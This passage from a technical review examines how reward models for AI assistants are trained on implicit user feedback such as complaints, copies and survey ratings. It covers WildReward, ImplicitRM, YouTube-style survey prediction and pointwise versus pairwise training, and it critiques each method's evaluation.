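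Random guessing would score 50%, so the first model had learned that refusals are bad. Refusals are rare in WildChat (Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the responses they sampled), and most are worded alike. If nearly every refusal in the training data comes with a complaint, the model can fit the data well by giving a low score to any response that begins with an apology and "I can't help with that". One per cent of 186,000 is 1,860, so 572 corrections could affect a large share of the refusals the model saw. With the corrections, the same wording is good after some requests and bad after others, so taking the request into account helps the model fit the data.

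The corrections also lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on another part of RM-Bench, where the request is harmless and the helpful answer is the right choice. The researchers don't mention this drop when they discuss the result. A model that scores all refusals low does very well on that part, so the original 97% was partly a product of the same bias. The unweighted average accuracy across the two parts rose from 63% to 81%, which is still a large improvement but smaller than the gain on the first part alone.

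The effect also depends on the rest of the data. Without the hidden positives, the same corrections raised accuracy on justified refusals from 39.7% to 68.3%.

Users also praise answers that the model should have refused to give. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that people tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request. WildReward's check covers only negative labels, so this praise stays in the data.

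### Turning four levels into one score

The labels run from 1 to 4 and have an order, but the steps between them need not be equal. Ordinal regression is a way to predict such labels. For a conversation and response $x$, the model gives three probabilities: that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(y>k)\,\log P(y>k\mid x) + \big(1-\mathbb{1}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

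where $\mathbb{1}(y>k)$ is 1 if the label is above $k$ and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k\mid x)$$

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2.7. These probabilities imply a 10% chance of label 1, 30% of label 2, 40% of label 3 and 20% of label 4. The average label, weighted by those chances, is also 2.7.

If the true label is 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.8, or 0.84. If the true label is 2, the loss is 1.24, and if it is 1, the loss is 3.44. So the correction is stronger when the prediction is further from what the user did. A method that treated the labels as four unrelated categories would ignore their order.

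The score discards some of what the model predicts. Probabilities of 0.57, 0.57 and 0.56 also give 2.7, but describe a response that 43% of users would reject and 56% would be delighted with. The formula also counts each step as one point, which assumes that the levels are equally spaced, although training doesn't assume this.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier, these scores have a fixed scale, so a 2.7 should mean the same for a poem as for a tax question. Peng and colleagues tested this on 948 WildChat responses kept out of training. WildReward separated positive from negative responses better than reward models trained on comparisons did. The test somewhat favours WildReward because a version of its own labelling procedure produced the labels. The researchers also removed complaints they judged to be matters of personal taste.

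### Where WildReward leads and where it trails

The researchers tested two versions based on the open model Qwen3, one with four billion parameters and one with eight billion. They compared both with eight existing reward models, most of them trained on large sets of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for the larger version.

| Benchmark | WildReward-8B | Best of the eight others |
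|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

It also trails slightly on the human-preference part of PPE, another benchmark, and leads slightly on the part that tests correctness.

WildReward's clearest lead is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and length favour the wrong response. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong, so the model learns not to favour length. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. The other reward models use older base models, and the researchers did not train Qwen3 on ordinary comparisons as a control. The claim that WildReward beats models with 70 billion parameters is true only on some tests, since the stronger of the two scores higher in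 every row of the table except the hard part of RM-Bench.

A better-controlled experiment varied the number of users while holding the amount of data constant. Reward models trained on messages from ten times as many people consistently scored higher, presumably because one person's habits distort the labels less when the data includes many other people.

WildReward also tends to be more accurate when its scores for two responses are further apart. Peng and colleagues used this difference as a measure of confidence and converted it into a probability using half of the pairs in the normal part of RM-Bench. On the other half, the average gap between that probability and the actual accuracy was 2.76 percentage points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM, another reward model. Keeping only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.2 raised accuracy to 87% and left about half of the pairs. Accuracy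 on the dropped pairs must have been under 70%, so a developer could send those to a stronger model or a person. However, these figures describe choices between two benchmark responses and don't establish that a predicted 60% chance of a positive label is correct for real users.

In the last test, the researchers trained a policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 20,000 prompts. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In the online version, the current policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the pair.

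| Test | Before | Online DPO with ArmoRM | Online DPO with WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83.6 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 49.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 78.7 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| Alpaca Eval 2.0 (open-ended) | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena Hard (open-ended) | 55.7 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
| Average | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.6 |

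When the researchers instead generated all the responses before training began, the average rose only to 58.6. They suggest that as the policy changed, the fixed responses stopped resembling what it wrote.

The largest gains are on the two open-ended tests, which Peng and colleagues take as evidence that WildReward captures authentic human preferences. But GPT-4o-mini judged both tests, and an LLM had also labelled the training data, so the policy may have partly learned to produce what LLMs rate highly. The gains in maths and instruction-following are smaller but less open to this doubt, because those answers can be checked by rule.

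### Whether complaints help a model improve

WildReward keeps only how satisfied the user was. A complaint often also contains information about what went wrong, and researchers disagree about whether that information helps improve a model.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of replacement for responses that had drawn complaints, one using the original response and the complaint, and the other answering the request from scratch. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on about 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, whose tasks are harder and over five times as long on average. GPT-4 scored the answers on both benchmarks, using a different scale for each.

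| Training data from WildChat | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, new answers from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, new answers from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

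Of the three kinds of training, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M produced the same pattern, except that Mistral no longer improved on MT-Bench. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, since training on random requests produced it too.

A reward model also compared the rewritten answers. On the LMSYS conversations, the version that used the complaint beat the version written from scratch only 19% of the time. When the reward model was given the complaint as well as the request, this rose to 48%, which is still no advantage.

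Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this kind of evaluation is at fault. They started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about maths and code, and good answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Another model wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different error: one reversed a cause and its effect, one omitted an essential detail, one swapped a name or number, and one inverted a piece of logic. The same model then wrote a short complaint, such as a user might type, about each of the 2,000 faulty answers.

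A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised every answer, once with the complaint and once without. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether the revision had dealt with the complaint. Separately, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and picked the better one. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| Data and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge picked the fixed answer when only the complaint led to a fix |
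|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its tables for the small model on inserted errors, but a similar gain.)

These complaints included the right answer, so it is not surprising that they helped the models fix more errors. Telling the models only that something was wrong also raised their success rates, by about 3 percentage points for the large model and about 10 for the small one.

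The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the revision made without it did not, so a perfect judge would score 100%. The judge could recognise these errors when little else differed, and picked the original answer over an almost identical faulty one at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without the complaint contained more stylistic changes, and the researchers found that the judge tended to reward polish over the correction.

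They also found that a model is worse at judging corrections to errors it can't fix unaided. Acting as a judge, Gemini 3 Flash picked the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed unaided, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with the complaint. Shi and colleagues had similarly found earlier that GPT-4 often failed to favour answers written to suit a user's stated preferences until they gave it those preferences as a checklist.

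The results for real complaints are much less certain than those for inserted errors. Human annotators checked samples of the judge's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem. Agreement was strong for inserted errors (kappa = 0.81) but much lower for real complaints (kappa = 0.24, based on 63 cases). If the judge was often wrong about which answer was fixed, some of its apparent mistakes in the last column may have been reasonable choices. The researchers did not have people compare the pairs of answers, because a small trial showed the task was too difficult.

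This undermines one part of Liu and colleagues' case. If automatic evaluators often miss a genuine fix, a revised answer's loss in such a comparison doesn't prove that the complaint was useless. Even so, Liu and colleagues' reward model showed no preference when its input included the complaint, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge compared answers without seeing the complaint.

The poor WildBench results are harder to dismiss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they trained no models, and correcting one answer using a complaint about it is easier than learning from thousands of complaints how to answer new requests. GPT-4 also scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so bias in its scoring could explain the poor results only if it obscured the benefit on WildBench but not on MT-Bench.

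Part of the disagreement may come from which complaints each group kept. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is right for that person, but a model trained to give one in reply to the first message learns to add conditions that nobody mentioned. Liu and colleagues kept such cases, and suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow WildBench's detailed instructions less closely. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to filter out such cases, which removed just over half of the real complaints.

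Neither study tests WildReward's method of learning a score from users' level of satisfaction and applying it to new answers. But the finding about judges matters for its labels. A user who writes that the code crashed has probably run it, and may know something that no judge could tell from reading the response. When the user's message is unclear and the judge rates the response instead, the label lacks that knowledge.

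## Correcting for users who give no feedback

Peng and colleagues could discard messages that expressed no opinion and still have both complaints and praise to learn from. A developer who trains on copying or heart reactions can't do this, because those signals are only ever positive. Without the responses that users didn't react to, there would be nothing to compare the positive cases with, so the developer has to decide how to interpret a lack of feedback.

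### Why silence is not disapproval

Wang and colleagues describe the problem with a short equation:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

$Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the response and 0 otherwise. $T$ is 1 if the user would act on a good opinion of this response, and 0 otherwise. $Y$ is what the product logs, with 1 for a copy and 0 for no copy. A copy requires both liking and readiness to act, so three of the four possible cases look the same in the log:

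| Group | Liked it ($Y^*$) | Would act ($T$) | Copied ($Y$) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 | Copies a good recipe |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 | Wanted a recipe to copy, but this one is no use |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 | Enjoys a chat and closes the app |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 | Finds a chat dull and closes the app |

This creates two problems in the data. The data has no certain negatives, because users may have liked any of the responses they didn't copy. It also has selection bias, because the propensity (the chance that $T$ is 1) is higher for factual answers than for small talk.

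Suppose a log contains 500 factual answers and 500 casual chats, and users liked 300 of each. They copied half of the factual answers they liked and a tenth of the chats they liked. The log then contains 150 copied answers and 30 copied chats, although users liked both kinds equally often. Users also liked 420 of the 820 responses they didn't copy.

The equation also assumes that a copy always means approval, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some clicks are accidental.

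### Simple corrections and what they assume

The easiest approach is to treat silence as disapproval and train the reward model to predict whether users copy a response. In the example, it would learn scores of 30% for factual answers and 6% for chats. If users acted on their opinions equally often in both tasks, every score would be too low by the same factor, and the ranking would still be right. If the rates differ, the ranking can be wrong too, and a policy trained on these scores would be rewarded for answering small talk with facts.

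Inverse-propensity weighting corrects for differences in how often users copy responses they like by giving each copy more weight where copying is rare. If users copy one in ten of the chats they like, each copied chat represents ten liked ones, so 30 copies imply 300 liked chats. If they copy one in two of the factual answers they like, each copy counts as two, so 150 copies also imply 300 liked answers. These totals are right only because the example supplies the propensities, meaning the share of liked responses that users copy. Large weights also magnify accidents, so at a propensity of 0.1%, a single stray tap counts as a thousand satisfied users.

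Positive-unlabelled learning deals with the missing negatives by treating copied responses as positives and the rest as an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. One common version calculates the training loss as if all the unlabelled responses were negative. It then uses the copied responses to estimate how much of that loss comes from positives in the mixture, and subtracts that amount. This version needs an estimate of the share of all responses that users liked, and usually assumes users were equally likely to copy any response they liked.

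In the example, users copied 180 of the 600 responses they liked, or 30%. Applying that figure to both tasks gives the last row of this table:

| Method | Factual answers liked | Chats liked |
|---|---|---|
| (true figure) | 60% | 60% |
| Silence treated as disapproval | 30% | 6% |
| Weighting with the correct propensities | 60% | 60% |
| Positive-unlabelled learning with one propensity | 100% | 20% |

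Positive-unlabelled learning gets the overall number of liked responses right but assigns too many of them to the task where people copy most.

### How ImplicitRM estimates the hidden groups

Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to handle both faults together. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, which two small networks take as input. One network produces an estimate $a$ of the chance that the user liked the response, and the other produces an estimate $b$ of the chance that the user would act.

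Each training step uses the current estimates to calculate the probability that each response belongs to each of the four groups. A copied response is certainly positive and active. For an uncopied response, the method divides the probability of each of the other three groups by $1-ab$, the probability of no copy.

Take an uncopied response with a 0.6 chance of being liked and a 0.3 chance that the user would act:

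- Positive and passive: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is 51% of 0.82.
- Negative and active: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 15%.
- Negative and passive: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or 34%.

The estimated chance that the user liked the response therefore falls only from 60% to 51% when the user doesn't copy it.

These probabilities become the targets for two losses. Let $q_i$ be the chance that the user liked response $i$, which adds together the two positive groups, and $s_i$ the chance that the user would have acted, which adds together the two active groups. For $N$ responses, the losses are

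$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[q_i \log a_i + (1-q_i)\log(1-a_i)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prop}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[s_i \log b_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-b_i)\Big]$$

In the example, $q$ is 0.51 and $s$ is 0.15, so training lowers $a$ from 0.6 towards 0.51 and $b$ from 0.3 towards 0.15. A copied response has a target of 1 in both losses, so it raises both estimates. The method holds the targets fixed while it updates the networks, then recalculates them for the next step. After training, the developer keeps the first network as the reward model.

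### Tests with simulated copying

Wang and colleagues simulated users' copying instead of recording it. They took three public datasets and split the ratings in each at the median into liked and not liked. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has overall scores given by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for how harmful a response is. To imitate a log of copies, they hid all the "not liked" labels and some of the "liked" ones. They then tested each method on data with the full labels.

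The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence treated as disapproval | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| A positive-unlabelled method (nnPU) | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
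| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The weighting method did so poorly partly because the version tested still treated uncopied responses as negative. ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, but it beat the best of the 15 other methods by only 0.03 to 0.05, so existing methods already gave most of the improvement over the simplest approach. SelectMix, a method for learning from mislabelled data, had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

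ImplicitRM helped more when more feedback was missing. Its R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than that of the simplest approach when only 10% of the liked responses were recorded as copied, and about 0.10 higher when 90% were.

Scores that are in the right order but too low also reduce R². Suppose users like half of all responses and copy half of those they like. A reward model that gives every liked response 0.5 and every other response 0 orders them perfectly, but its R² is 0.5. That model would be as good at choosing the best of several responses as a model with an R² of 1.

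The downstream test is more informative on this point. Wang and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards, so uniformly low scores make little difference. An LLM judge then gave the share of the policies' answers to harmful requests that were safe:

| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
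|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, silence treated as disapproval | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, silence treated as disapproval | 90.8% | 92.2% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM | 98.2% | 98.7% | 89.7% |

ImplicitRM also beat the three other methods in this test, by 2 to 6.5 percentage points. But the judge counted any firm refusal as safe, so a policy that refused every request would have scored 100%. The simulated users also "copied" responses that the dataset labelled as less harmful, whereas a real user who asks how to hide malware from antivirus software is more likely to copy the instructions than a refusal.

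A more basic limitation is that the simulation reproduces the missing negatives but not the difference between factual answers and small talk that motivated the method. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers hid positives at random, so every liked response had the same chance of appearing as a copy. They gave disliked responses a lower propensity, but this has no effect on the log because a disliked response never counts as copied. ImplicitRM's lead over positive-unlabelled learning must therefore come from something other than correcting for that difference. Wang and colleagues also tested versions with one of the two corrections switched off, but their text and table disagree about which version is which.

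### Why copies alone cannot separate liking from acting

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's loss for liking is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate if every user's opinion were known. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are already correct. But ImplicitRM calculates those probabilities from the estimates it is learning, so the theorem does not show that training will lead to the right answer.

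A log of copied responses may not show how users felt about the responses they didn't copy, because different rates of liking can produce the same log. Suppose users copy a certain kind of response 18% of the time. Perhaps they like 60% of these responses and copy 30% of the ones they like, or perhaps they like 90% and copy 20% of those. Both explanations fit the log equally well, but users liked 51% of the uncopied responses under the first and 88% under the second.

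ImplicitRM's updates can't determine which of the two is correct. If training starts with estimates of 0.6 and 0.3, the copied 18% have a target of 1 for liking and the other 82% have a target of 0.51. The average target is 0.60, so the estimate doesn't change. If training starts with 0.9 and 0.2, the average target is 0.90, and again the estimate doesn't change. Because this is what statisticians call an identification problem, collecting a million more responses of the same kind would measure the 18% more precisely but wouldn't help separate it into the two estimates.

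Nothing in the method determines which of its two networks estimates liking. Both have the same structure and take the same input, and swapping their estimates, $a$ and $b$, turns each network's loss into the other's. If both estimates start at 0.5 and users copy 18% of the responses, the updates keep the estimates equal and move both to about 0.42, the square root of 0.18.

This also makes the R² results harder to interpret. The copying rate is always at or below the true share of users who liked a response. Dividing it between two networks raises the estimate of liking. A moderate increase brings the estimate closer to the truth, even if the division is arbitrary. In the example, 0.42 is much closer to 0.6 than 0.18 is. Part of ImplicitRM's advantage could come from this effect.

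A real network has less freedom than these examples suggest, because it has to give similar responses similar estimates. This can help when nearly everyone likes the best factual answers and propensity depends only on the task, because the rate at which people copy those answers is then the propensity for factual questions. But a developer would have to know that nearly everyone likes those answers, and can't learn this from copies alone.

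### Information that would settle the question

The most direct solution is to pick responses at random and ask their readers whether they liked them. If 60% of readers say yes for both factual answers and chats, the developer can divide the copying rates of 30% and 6% by 0.6 to get propensities of 0.5 and 0.1. The sample doesn't need to be large, since 200 replies for each task would give the 60% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

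The product needs to choose which responses users are asked about, and most users need to answer. If users can ignore the question, their propensity to answer it replaces their propensity to volunteer feedback. A product could require a random group of users to rate a response before continuing, which sets $T$ to 1 for that group. This would annoy people, and some would tap anything to get past the question.

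A developer may also know the propensity from another source, such as a trial in which participants used the product normally and then reviewed every response. The estimate is useful only if the participants' habits resemble those of ordinary users.

Another option is to use a second signal to estimate how many chats users liked, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Suppose that of the 500 chats, users copied 30, gave 60 a thumbs-up, and did both for 6. If copying and thumbs-ups are independent among people who liked the chat, the share of copied chats with a thumbs-up, one in five, should also hold for all liked chats. The 60 chats with a thumbs-up are then about a fifth of the liked chats, so users liked about 300.

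The two signals are probably not independent, because some people use every button and others use none. If the same people tended to give both signals and the overlap were 12, the calculation would give only 150 liked chats. A second signal therefore helps most when it depends on different habits from the first.

### Predicting the answers to surveys

Recommendation systems have used surveys in this way for years. *On YouTube's recommendation system* explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Since few viewers fill in a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. YouTube keeps some real answers out of training to check the predictions.

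Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google (2020) report in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that about 2% of users respond to surveys on a large commercial platform, which they do not name. Response rates were higher where satisfaction was higher, so a model trained on the answers alone would overestimate users' satisfaction.

Surveys have an important advantage over copying because the log records which surveys users saw and which they answered, including answers from dissatisfied users. An unanswered survey is therefore definitely a non-response, whereas a user who doesn't copy a response may have disliked it or just taken no action. This allows the researchers to train one part of a network to predict whether a user will answer a survey, and to weight each answer by the inverse of the predicted probability while another part learns to predict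 satisfaction.

Two adjustments help keep the weights reliable. Because 98% of the surveys went unanswered, the response predictor was trained on equal numbers of answered and unanswered ones, and its probabilities were then corrected to match the true response rate. The weights were also limited to the range between the inverses of the 25th and 75th percentiles of predicted response rates. This limit adds a little bias but stops a few unlikely respondents from dominating the training.

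The weighting reduced errors for users and items with low predicted response rates without increasing errors for the others. In an A/B test, it also reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, with the largest reduction among the users who answered surveys least often. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often.

The weights can correct only for differences that the system records. As *User Sentiment as a Success Metric (2019)* explains, the usual methods for missing data assume that observed variables fully account for what is missing. Suppose that half of the viewers with the same recorded history liked a video. If 3% of the viewers who liked it respond and 1% of the others do, three-quarters of the answers will be positive. These viewers all have the same predicted response rate, so their answers get the same weight, and the estimate stays at 75% instead of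 the true 50%.

YouTube's check on held-back answers has the same weakness. Those answers come from people who chose to respond, so the check can show that the model predicts well for respondents but not for everyone else.

### Using predicted answers as a reward

In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025, first presented in 2021), Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues went further and trained a recommender on predicted survey answers. They began by comparing more than two million survey answers with how much of each item the user had finished. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more, but ratings varied widely among people who had finished the same proportion, so engagement alone would have missed much of what the surveys measured.

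The recommender is a network that reads a user's history and chooses items to suggest. The researchers added a second output that predicts the chance of a four- or five-star survey answer. This output uses what the network has learned about users and items from the far more plentiful engagement data, but training it does not change that shared part of the network. Because most survey answers were positive, the researchers gave the negative ones three to five times as much weight, which worked best, and then corrected the resulting probabilities. As a single predictor of satisfaction, the item's identity was better than the time a user had spent on it.

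The reward for an item is its engagement value multiplied by the predicted chance of satisfaction if that chance is above 0.75, and zero otherwise. For an item with an engagement value of 10, the reward is 8 if the predicted chance is 0.8 and zero if it is 0.7. When the researchers multiplied without the cutoff, unsatisfying engagement fell, but satisfying engagement did not rise significantly.

They tested the system for over a month against a recommender rewarded only for engagement:

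| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| Five-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissed items | −3.03% |

The first two measures depend on predicted answers, though from a separate model with different inputs. The other measures track actual user behaviour, and they moved in the same direction. The improvements are small, but the change affected only one of several components that proposed items, and the platform already had a mature system.

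Later systems use similar methods. *USM (2024)* predicts users' answers to surveys shown in a feed and reduces response bias with a separate model of which users submit answers. In A/B tests, it lowered the rates at which surveyed users reported sexual or inappropriate content by 1.4% to 3.9%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation (2026)* reviews earlier work and concludes that most approaches still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or training on past data.

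### Predicted ratings for AI assistants

The closest equivalent for assistants is PULSE, which Chen, Malhotra and colleagues built for the coding agent OpenHands (*How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, 2025). Whenever the agent finishes a piece of work, the chat window displays a five-star rating prompt. Users rated about 5% of interactions, which gave 1,747 rated sessions out of more than 36,000.

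A model fills in the missing ratings from 15 features of a session, such as the user's mood, the kind of task, and whether the agent pushed its code to a repository at the end. To compare two versions of the agent, the researchers estimate the average satisfaction $\mu$ with each:

$$\hat\mu = \bar{Y}_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\big(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

$\bar{Y}_{\text{rated}}$ is the average of the real ratings, and the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions. The coefficient $\lambda$ is larger when the predictions track the ratings more closely. If the model always predicts half a star too much, the error appears in both averages and cancels out. This method, called prediction-powered inference, made the confidence intervals almost 40% narrower on average. Collecting nearly three times as many ratings would narrow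 them by roughly the same amount.

The method is valid only if rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. In that case, the average of the real ratings is already unbiased, and the predictions just make it less noisy. PULSE therefore reduces uncertainty due to chance but does not correct for users who rate only when they are pleased. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features and found that users sent moderately more messages in rated sessions. The other differences were small, but the comparison can't show whether two users with similar sessions felt the same way about them.

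A model can also estimate missing ratings from what users did after reading an answer. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries above search results. They collected 6,589 ratings through a pop-up questionnaire and recorded how long users looked at the summary, which results they opened and what they searched for next. These actions are ambiguous. Someone who spends a long time on one of the search results may need information the summary left out, or may have become curious about a related topic.

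The STaRS system uses a language model to interpret each user action in light of the query and the text, then predicts a rating from one to five. On 1,318 searches kept out of training, its predictions correlated at 0.46 with the users' own ratings. The best conventional model of user behaviour reached 0.41, and the best LLM judge that saw only the query and the summary reached 0.37. Users' actions therefore provide some information beyond the text, but most of the variation in ratings remains unexplained. These figures apply only to users who filled in the questionnaire.

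STaRS requires data on how the user behaved, so it can't score a new response that nobody has read. A developer could use it to label logged responses and then train an ordinary reward model on those labels, as with labels from follow-up messages. Any error in the filled-in ratings would carry over into the reward model.

Some companies avoid the problem of non-response by asking experts instead of users. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that scores satisfaction for whole conversations, trained on 700 conversations labelled by experts. Scoring 100,000 conversations costs about $4, so the company can score all of its traffic, including conversations with users who never give feedback. The system's scores agreed well with the experts' (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they predict what an expert would conclude from reading the conversation, which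 may differ from what the user thought.

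## Training on single responses or on matched comparisons

Even with its gaps filled in, a log consists mostly of single responses. One user gave a thumbs-up to a packing list and another ignored a poem, but neither saw a second response to the same prompt. A developer can fit a classifier to these separate labels, which is called pointwise training. Pairwise training instead needs two responses to the same prompt and evidence about which was better.

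For pointwise training, let $\ell_i$ be 1 if response $y_i$ got a positive label and 0 if it didn't. The prompt $x_i$ includes the earlier conversation. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\ell_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i)\big) + (1-\ell_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(r(x_i,y_i))\big)\Big]$$

Pairwise training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, on each pair. Under the similar loss for single responses, a score of 1.0 predicts a 73% chance of a positive label. A score from pairwise training is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

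### What a single label mixes together

Suppose that a response's score is the sum of two parts, one for the conversation and one for the response. A cheerful conversation contributes −2 and a frustrated one −4, and a good response adds 1. The chances of a thumbs-up are then:

| Conversation | Poor response | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 12% | 27% |
| Frustrated | 2% | 5% |

A poor response to a cheerful user gets more than twice as many thumbs-ups as a good response to a frustrated one. In a matched pair, the conversation contributes the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it and leaves a difference of 1 in either row.

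A classifier with plenty of data on all four cases would also rank the responses correctly, but logs rarely contain much data on all four. A chatbot tends to answer cheerful messages cheerfully, so exclamation marks and good moods appear together, and the classifier can't easily learn which of them led to the thumbs-up. If it gives higher scores to exclamation marks, a policy trained on those scores will use them with everyone. Han and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, in which feedback at the end of a long conversation may be due to the last response, an earlier one or something the user wrote.

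### Splitting Anthropic's pairs

To see how much is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues ran a small experiment on Anthropic's public helpfulness data, in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They kept one response from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if people had preferred it and 0 if not. This left a set of unrelated conversations with binary labels.

They trained one reward model on the original pairs with the comparison loss and another on the split data with binary cross-entropy, then tested how often each scored the preferred response higher in held-out pairs. The model trained on split data was about 3% less accurate, but the gap shrank with training and was marginal after 100,000 samples. A third model, trained on both halves of each pair with binary cross-entropy, also did worse than the one trained on comparisons.

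This shows that a classifier can learn to rank responses to the same prompt from only one response per prompt. But the split data is much cleaner than a real log. Each label came from someone who had read both responses, so it reflects a comparison. The researchers also kept the winner or loser of each pair at random, so about half the responses to any kind of prompt are labelled positive, and the classifier can't lower its loss by recognising the topic or the user's mood, as it could in the table above.

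In a real log, the labels come from different users with different habits. Meta's later work on its AI characters found that predictors scored responses by the type of conversation, which the experiment rules out. The 3% is therefore better read as the loss from training without pairs when the labels have no other problems.

*KTO* (2024) trains a policy directly on responses marked as good or bad. Some of its tests used a similar conversion, keeping one response per prompt from preference data, and have the same limitation.

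### When pairs help and when they don't

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two methods mathematically for numerical rewards. They assume that the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the response, which the model can learn, and an arbitrary part that depends only on the prompt. Pointwise training fits each reward, while pairwise training fits the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The prompt-only part cancels in that difference, so it adds an error term only to the bound for pointwise training. They also construct a case in which pointwise training fails and pairwise training finds the best policy.

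However, taking differences discards information. If the responses to each prompt are nearly all alike in the respect that matters, most pairs provide little training signal, but pointwise training can still use comparisons across prompts. In simulations with no prompt-only part, pointwise training did better whenever the data contained any of the rarer kind of response. As the prompt-only part grew, pairwise training overtook pointwise training.

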